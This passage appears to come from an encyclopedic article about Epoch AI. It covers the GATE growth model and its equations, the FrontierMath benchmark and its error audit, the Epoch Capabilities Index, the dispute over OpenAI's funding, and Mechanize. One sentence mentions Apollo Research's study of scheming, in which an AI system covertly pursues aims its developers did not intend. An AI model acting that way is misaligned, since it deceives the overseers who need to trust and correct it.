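They took regulation more seriously. Large training runs need so much hardware that they are hard to hide, so governments could restrict them for a while. But the restrictions would have to last for decades and cover most of the world, while better algorithms made training cheaper and easier to hide. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to protect its lead in the industrial revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans, and England had repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison shows how hard it is to keep a profitable technology from spreading abroad. It is weaker evidence about whether a government can limit AI at home, for example by requiring a human doctor or lawyer to approve each decision.

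The nine objections are also related, so Erdil and Besiroglu warned against treating them as independent. If intelligence turns out to be less useful than the models assume, automation will be slower, bottlenecks will be tighter and regulation will be easier to maintain.

The paper's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and then explosive growth will occur this century, while its discussion gives the same odds of explosive growth if AI automates nearly everything. These estimates are consistent only if such automation is almost certain. The conditional estimate fits the argument better, because the paper examines how AI would affect growth and hardly discusses whether AI that capable will arrive.

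### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch combined the two questions in one simulation, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI perform more of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and part of that output goes back into AI.

The price of effective compute depends on H, the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and S, the gain from better software.

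cost of effective compute = 1 / (H × S)

Research spending R raises both. For hardware the equation is:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

The constant θ sets how productive research is, and λ sets how strongly research responds to extra spending. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Software follows the same equation with its own constants.

AI systems can also handle harder tasks if they spend more compute on each answer:

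total capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is how many times more compute the system may use while working, and m, between 1 and 2, determines how much training compute this can replace. If m is 2, a model trained on 10³⁰ FLOP that uses 100 times more compute per task matches one trained on 10³¹ FLOP.

In GATE, a single "social planner" divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over time. The model has no competing companies or nervous investors. In the basic version, the planner knows that enough compute will eventually automate every task. Because world wages total roughly $50 trillion a year, the planner spends heavily to automate tasks sooner.

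In the launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that the model's default run immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, and called this unrealistic. Three months later, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave the share as 24%, or $25 trillion in 2025. In the same run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they considered "extremely unlikely". Epoch advised readers to use GATE for qualitative insight rather than precise predictions.

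Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers who lose their jobs never find others. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. The first two changes cut initial investment only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less, but took the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little. The gap is at least as good evidence that the model omits something investors can see. Potlogea and Ho themselves listed missing robots, slow adoption and imperfect competition as limitations.

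Economists have been divided. Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, praised it as a rich framework and expected it to have a real impact. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the paper, were astonished by the 23% figure. Mainstream forecasts are far lower. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a survey of predictions, lists an OECD estimate of 0.25% to 0.6%, a European Central Bank paper at 0.29%, and Epoch at 30%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

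### Forecasts and outcomes

Epoch has also made nearer-term projections. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that extends existing trends to the end of the decade. According to its summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, continued scaling would bring AI investment to hundreds of billions of dollars and require gigawatts of power, and AI could raise productivity in scientific research. The report covers software, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

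On the Epoch AI podcast *AI in 2040*, speakers giving their personal views discussed economic growth of 10% a year by 2035. One said their own forecasts break down by 2040.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Forecasters were least accurate on Cybench, a hacking test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%.

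People who have worked at Epoch still disagree about dates. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a signed essay on Epoch's site, gives a 47% chance of TAI before 2043. Erdil, a co-author of the explosive-growth paper who has since left Epoch, took part in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His median is later than the Direct Approach's median of 2029 for TAI, though full automation is a more demanding standard.

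The growth models depend on how AI capability translates into economic output, which benchmark scores do not test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found little direct evidence of how much a given improvement in AI raises GDP. It cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Until better data exist, GATE and the 2023 review can show how growth would respond if AI replaced most labor cheaply, and how severe a bottleneck would have to be to prevent a boom, but not when AI will replace most labor cheaply. The Direct Approach does give a date, but it shifts by more than forty years depending on a guess about how well people can spot machine writing.

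## Tests of AI systems, and how Epoch has been received

The 2022 agenda did not include testing AI systems. Yet in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla, the organization's director, called the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Epoch's best-known work. FrontierMath also led to the first of two disputes over how far outsiders could trust Epoch.

### FrontierMath

AI developers train their models on much of the public internet, so the training data may include the questions in a published test. Epoch therefore paid mathematicians to write new problems and kept almost all of them private. More than 60 took part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A specialist needs several hours for a typical problem and several days for the hardest.

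The model submits a short piece of code that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and a program gives it one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run its own code while it works and use up to a million tokens. Only 12 problems are public.

When Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of it, according to Fortune (2025). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 the best score in Epoch's own tests was 24.8%, from GPT-5. It also questions how far such benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, because nobody marks the steps, and a model might reach the right answer through memory, pattern matching or a shortcut. FrontierMath's creators tried to choose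 answers that are hard to guess, which reduces but does not remove this problem.

The original problems, now called Tiers 1 to 3, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Mathematicians wrote or improved most of them at a symposium, where a panel of experts tested and approved them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that some of the Tier 4 problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

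The best score at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. But the developers had set no limit on the system's computation, so the score is not strictly comparable with Epoch's standard runs. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had solved the last problem no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems could no longer distinguish the best models.

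GPT-6 Astra worked on a revised set of FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The final figure was 42%. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 43 in Tier 4. Such errors can cap scores, because a model may get no credit for a correct solution. The revision raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts.

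The errors explain little of the rise in scores on Tier 4. Nineteen of its 50 original problems were faulty, but even if no model could have scored on those, the launch score of 5% would have been only about 8% on the other 31. The more important lesson is that experts can misjudge such problems. The mathematicians who built this tier, the hardest, missed errors in more than a third of it, and Epoch guessed that some problems would take "decades" to solve, but they took 14 months.

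Epoch had already begun work on a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems. It consists of unsolved math problems whose solutions a computer can check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models score near 100%, a benchmark can no longer rank them, and scores on old and new benchmarks are hard to compare. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale. Google DeepMind funded the research. Epoch uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), launched in October 2025, and says in its *Overview* that it holds full rights over the index.

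The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 exceeds that difficulty by 4.6. Multiplying 4.6 by WeirdML's slope of 0.08 gives about 0.37, which the formula converts to an expected score of 59%.

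| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. A model needs to gain only about 13 points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

A computer estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

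Their method did not use the models' release dates or training compute, so it did not assume the steady rise they found in the best models' capability. Around April 2024 the rise became almost twice as fast, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's scale. This fell just short of the doubling they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration, and their detector was not very reliable. On simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time. But METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found a similar change using a different method. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, and in 2024 the doubling time of that length appeared to drop from seven months to four.

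For the public index, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. Later that month, Epoch wrote in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record.

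Epoch changed its estimation method the same month. The old method gave a single best-fitting value for each model. The new one is Bayesian, meaning it calculates how probable each possible value is, given the scores. Epoch now publishes the average of these values and a range that contains the model's capability with 90% probability. It can also estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had both scored 169 in October, and the new method gives Astra a 72% chance of being the more capable. The scores hardly changed, moving by about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4.

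One number can describe a model well only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. They largely are, but Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Epoch now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

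The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so those models may be further behind than the index suggests.

A high ECI does not guarantee good office work. In October 2026 Epoch's Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six leading models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, with about as much background as a new employee gets. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, Stewart reported, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading models handled coding and data analysis well but had more trouble designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

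### OpenAI's money

The FrontierMath authors signed agreements to keep their problems secret, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or in shared online editors. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch told some contributors that an AI lab was involved, without naming it, and by Sevilla's account it disclosed the relationship only to those who explicitly asked.

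Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public. Epoch asked before FrontierMath launched in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

In January 2025 one of the contractors complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the organization had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He said OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only in a "verbal agreement". He also mentioned a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which Epoch could use to check OpenAI's results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote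 that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the o3 score, though he personally believed it was legitimate.

Epoch then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the solutions to all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could have told all contributors at least that an AI company was sponsoring the work, because the contract allowed it.

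Critics on LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Some contributors had probably hoped to help the public anticipate dangerous abilities, and had instead given one developer a tool for building them. The economist Paul Romer criticized both the secret payment and OpenAI's privileged access in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Jason Rute was more forgiving in a discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* among users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. He expected the results to stand "more-or-less under scrutiny" and thought Epoch was sincerely trying to put things right.

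The 25% score that OpenAI reported for o3 remains hard to assess. Nine months later, no model had reached 25% in Epoch's own tests. But OpenAI had run o3 itself, and scores depend heavily on the setup and on how much computation a model may use.

The evidence from Tier 4 is better. OpenAI commissioned that tier too and had 28 of its 48 private problems, while Epoch held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-back problems and three of the 28 that OpenAI had. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, though the numbers are small. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the revision. At least 13 of those 41 were held-back problems, and Astra missed at most one of them. If OpenAI had still not seen them, its access to the others does not explain the score.

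Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to name sponsors when it released a benchmark. In June 2025 Sevilla also promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access to them. He conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI. Epoch's published client list includes OpenAI for a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on Open Problems.

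### Mechanize and neutrality

In April 2025 Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that aims to "enable the full automation of the economy". It planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn people's jobs, starting with office work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) named Erdil and Barnett, Besiroglu's co-authors on Epoch's forecasting papers, as the other founders. Sevilla later said three employees had left with Besiroglu. Hobbhahn, another of Epoch's founders, had started Apollo Research, a safety organization that studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

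Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor". Another critic saw the new company as a sign that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more powerful AI, the worry ofer had raised in 2022.

Chris Leong argued on the EA Forum that forecasting organizations need staff who disagree about AI risk, because a team that all thinks alike will produce biased forecasts. But a team with mixed views also depends on outsiders sharing information freely. If its less worried members use what they learn to speed up AI, people will stop sharing, and organizations will become wary of hiring anyone who disagrees. Leong called this a "massive burning of the commons" and predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money.

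One commenter replied that Epoch could not recruit people with different views and also expect all of them to avoid projects that safety advocates dislike. Another suggested that Epoch could add variety by hiring people who expect advanced AI to take decades but still oppose speeding it up. Staff would then still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, but not about whether faster progress is good.

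Barnett defended Mechanize, arguing that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today and would not predictably cause enough long-term harm to outweigh them. He also doubted that automating software engineering would set off runaway progress. Even if he is right about both, Leong's complaint about trust still stands, because it concerns how Epoch's former staff used their position as well as what their company will do.

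Sevilla answered in June 2025 that Epoch was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would be good for society, and that its staff disagreed about it. Epoch would take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided their main purpose was public understanding. It would not recommend policies. It might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch.

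In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues wrote that Epoch would "support AI strategy" and improve forecasts of transformative AI. In its *2022 impact report*, Epoch said it wanted to "enable better governance" of the coming economic transition, partly by studying which levers could influence AI progress. By 2025 its mission was to improve society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. Its research had changed less than its stated aims, which had shifted from helping to steer the transition to informing whoever might steer it.

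The founders had never promised to slow AI down, so Epoch broke no stated commitment. Safety-minded readers still had reasons to expect an ally, because Epoch's first grant came from a program on the risks of advanced AI and Epoch had a procedure for holding back harmful work. Sevilla also told critics that he had become more skeptical of AI risk since founding Epoch.

### Who uses the work, and who pays for it

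Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in the press and reports during 2025. Its examples include the *Financial Times*, a research note from the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency's report on energy and AI. Our World in Data republishes FrontierMath results. Epoch worked with Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, on a report about the cost of developing AI.

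Epoch's clients include the EU AI Office and Britain's technology ministry, and its staff have briefed members of the US Congress. Officials consult Epoch, but this does not show that it shaped any particular law, including rules that apply to models above a set amount of training compute.

AI companies also use Epoch's methods. *Epoch AI*, a notebook page on the organization, describes an internal version of the ECI that Anthropic built with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. In testimonials that Epoch published, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said his company used the Rosetta Stone method to understand its unreleased models, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said his team had taken its rate of software progress from the ECI. Muehlhauser said in a third testimonial that Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for Coefficient Giving's work on AI timelines.

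Epoch chose which testimonials to print, and some of the people who wrote them have ties to Epoch. Shah helped write the Rosetta Stone paper, and Muehlhauser works for Epoch's main funder. The testimonials are still informative because they describe which decisions or models Epoch's numbers were used in, which a count of press mentions cannot show.

In early 2025 Epoch separated from Rethink Priorities and became an independent nonprofit. At the end of that year its board members were Sevilla, Maria de la Lama, and Cotra and Davidson, who wrote the first forecasts Epoch had examined. Epoch raised $10.3 million in 2025, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff. Besides OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its clients have included Elon Musk's xAI and investment firms such as Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that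 this will give it more money if AI advances quickly and its work matters most. These investments, which Epoch discloses, give an organization neutral about AI progress a financial stake in that progress.

Leong's prediction about money has not come true. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Epoch $22.7 million, by far the largest grant Epoch has received. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving has given about $48 million since 2022, more than 90% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Epoch has its own board and many paying clients, but it still depends mainly on Coefficient Giving, which funded it at the start.
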